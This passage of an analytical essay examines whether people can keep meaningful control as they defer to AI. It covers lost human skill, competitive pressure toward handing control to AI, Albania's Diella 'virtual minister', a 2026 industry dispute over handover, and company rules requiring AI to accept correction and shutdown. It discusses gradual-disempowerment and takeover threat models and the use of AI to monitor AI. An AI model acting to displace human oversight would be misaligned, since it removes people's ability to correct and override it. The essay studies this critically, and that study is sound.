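Sharma and colleagues don't count deference or lost skill as disempowering in themselves. A sailor who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars may still see his situation accurately and act on his own values. By that standard Tom is fully empowered, and so is the principal who approves 86 per cent of decisions without looking. The study's low rates are reassuring about manipulation and delusion, but because each rating covers only one conversation, they can't show whether people who defer sensibly could manage without the assistant.

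### Something to go back to

The sailor's lost skill matters if GPS fails. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the 2000s and resumed in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could attack GPS. The navy could recover the skill fairly easily because astronomers still knew the method and sextants were still sold. A country would find it harder to rebuild a treasury's forecasting department 20 years after closing it.

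The alternative can be worse than the adviser, but it must be good enough for people to fall back on. Suppose a diagnostic system errs in 2 cases out of 100, doctors in good practice err in 8, and doctors who have relied on the system for years err in 20. If the system deteriorates until it errs in 12, a hospital whose doctors are in good practice should stop using it, but one whose doctors are out of practice should continue, because they would make more errors without it. The staff at the second hospital are acting rationally and without compulsion, yet the system's error rate could rise nearly tenfold from its original level before they had reason to stop using it.

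Withdrawal can also be possible but expensive. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a principal lets the agent act first and can reverse a decision later at some loss to herself, much as a legislature can remove a president by impeachment. The principal will reverse only the decisions that harm her more than the reversal would. An expensive override still protects people against disasters, but it leaves them exposed to any number of smaller losses. If changing advisers costs a city £5 million, a single bad decision that costs £1 million won't lead the city to change, though it should change if it expects six such decisions.

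### Stopping together

People may each be free to stop deferring to AI but unable to stop as a group. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen to humanity without any AI system seizing power. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI would increasingly outcompete people in the economy, culture and other systems that societies depend on. As people became less central to those systems, they would lose the ability to keep the systems aligned with human values. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the tax, these institutions would need people less.

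Competition helps explain why people might hand over control to AI systems. Imagine twelve banks that all let an AI system decide on loans. Each has the formal authority to switch the system off, but a bank that went back to human loan officers on its own would take a week to answer customers instead of a minute, and would lose them to the other eleven. In a remark quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an OpenAI employee who writes as roon makes the same point about organisations in general. It is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, roon says, but organisations "converge to bringing it about faster", whatever their original goals.

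One objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask them where this was leading and how to prevent it. A superhuman adviser would presumably warn the banks, and parliament could then require all twelve to keep human officers. The argument therefore needs a further premise, either that the advisers aren't trustworthy or that competition is too strong for anyone to act on their warnings. The second is quite plausible when the competition is between countries, since no parliament can bind them all.

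Another objection is that democracies generally treat pensioners well because they vote, even though they do little paid work and few of them are soldiers. People might likewise live well on the income from machines and keep their formal authority. But pensioners also have two safeguards that an AI workforce would not provide unless people built substitutes. The officials who pay pensions are people who expect to draw one, and an army that refused to accept an election result would be made up of voters' relatives.

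Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, thinks people could keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but points out that it would require limiting the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. So the proposal also depends on people being able to slow AI progress together.

### Albania's virtual minister

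In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. It was supposed to take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so the system gained very little formal power and Rama had formal authority over it from the start.

The virtual minister doesn't seem to have gained much real authority either. The economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated announcement by the government's Media and Information Agency. This was still an aim in November 2026, when Rama told a forum in Paris that he wanted procurement to run entirely on AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim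 loje*. That month the virtual minister also presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video, as 24 Orë reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

So Diella, which has a title but apparently little control over decisions, is nearly the opposite of the adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model. The more immediate danger is that officials could use the machine to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. Whether or not that accusation is true, a voter who believed that a machine had awarded a contract would not know which official to question.

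If Rama gets his wish, Albania would need three things to keep an override: officials who can still evaluate a bid, a way of awarding contracts while the system is out of use, and a court that can cancel an award when a losing bidder complains. A prime minister's right to switch the system off would be of little use if every ministry had dismissed its purchasing staff.

### The dispute of November 2026

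In November 2026, the leaders of the large AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their reasoning is close to step 5 of the argument for obedience. They think that if AI proves to be better than people at work such as curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control for themselves. Supporters argue by analogy that if self-driving cars prove safer, people should drive much less, if at all.

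Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in a February interview that people should want AI to take over life-and-death decisions. Amodei also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The second remark resembles Raz's independence condition, though Amodei applied it to society as well as to private life.

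Others in the industry rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, he wrote, and society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios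 reporting on AI and free will*, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with that criticism (Constantin, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, 2026).

Castro suggests that the two sides may differ less in practice than it sounds. Nobody quoted in these reports proposed to abolish parliaments, and all the companies sell systems that do more and more of people's work. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but it is mainly about formal authority. A government could keep all its powers while AI systems write its forecasts, draft its laws and choose the three options the minister sees. Each of these is a task, but together they could settle most of what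 the government does. Altman's and Wang's appeals to human control also leave open whether people actually make the decisions, because a minister who approves everything without reading it is still formally in control.

A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, and at first she can take the wheel or sell the car. Thirty years later she may no longer know how to drive, and the city may have removed the signs that human drivers need. She would have consented to every stage and been safer at each one. Whether losing the option to drive matters depends on who decides how the cars behave, and on whether she and her fellow citizens can change those decisions.

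Some people in the industry doubt that deferring to AI will really be a choice. In a lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus, and developed the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man building AI at a large laboratory who said that he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome. Mowshowitz thinks the companies know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative he knows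 of that isn't at least as bad is to not build superintelligent AI.

This weakens step 7 however good the advice is. If people defer because they see no way to avoid it, their deference isn't voluntary in the sense that Raz's reply to Wolff requires. By contrast, the hiker chose to use her compass and could have left it at home.

### What the companies' rules protect

The companies' published rules give human control a high priority. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI based its models' rules on faithfulness to human intent and listed human agency among the models' five values. The models are to serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct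 AI, though Claude may object openly. Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above finishing a task and requires its models to accept being shut down, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

If the training works, these rules make a system accept correction, so it won't resist people who want to stop it. But an override also requires people who can tell when to stop the system and who have something to use instead, and the rules can't ensure either. For example, a hospital's doctors could forget how to read scans even if the model they relied on followed all three documents perfectly.

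The rules also do not settle which people are in control. OpenAI sets the limits within which its models serve their users, and each company can rewrite its own rules. A user can usually cancel her subscription, which protects her as long as she has another good adviser to turn to. If every ministry and hospital in her country relies on the same one, she has little more control over its developer than the slave has over his kindly master, unless a legislature or a court can tell the developer what to do.
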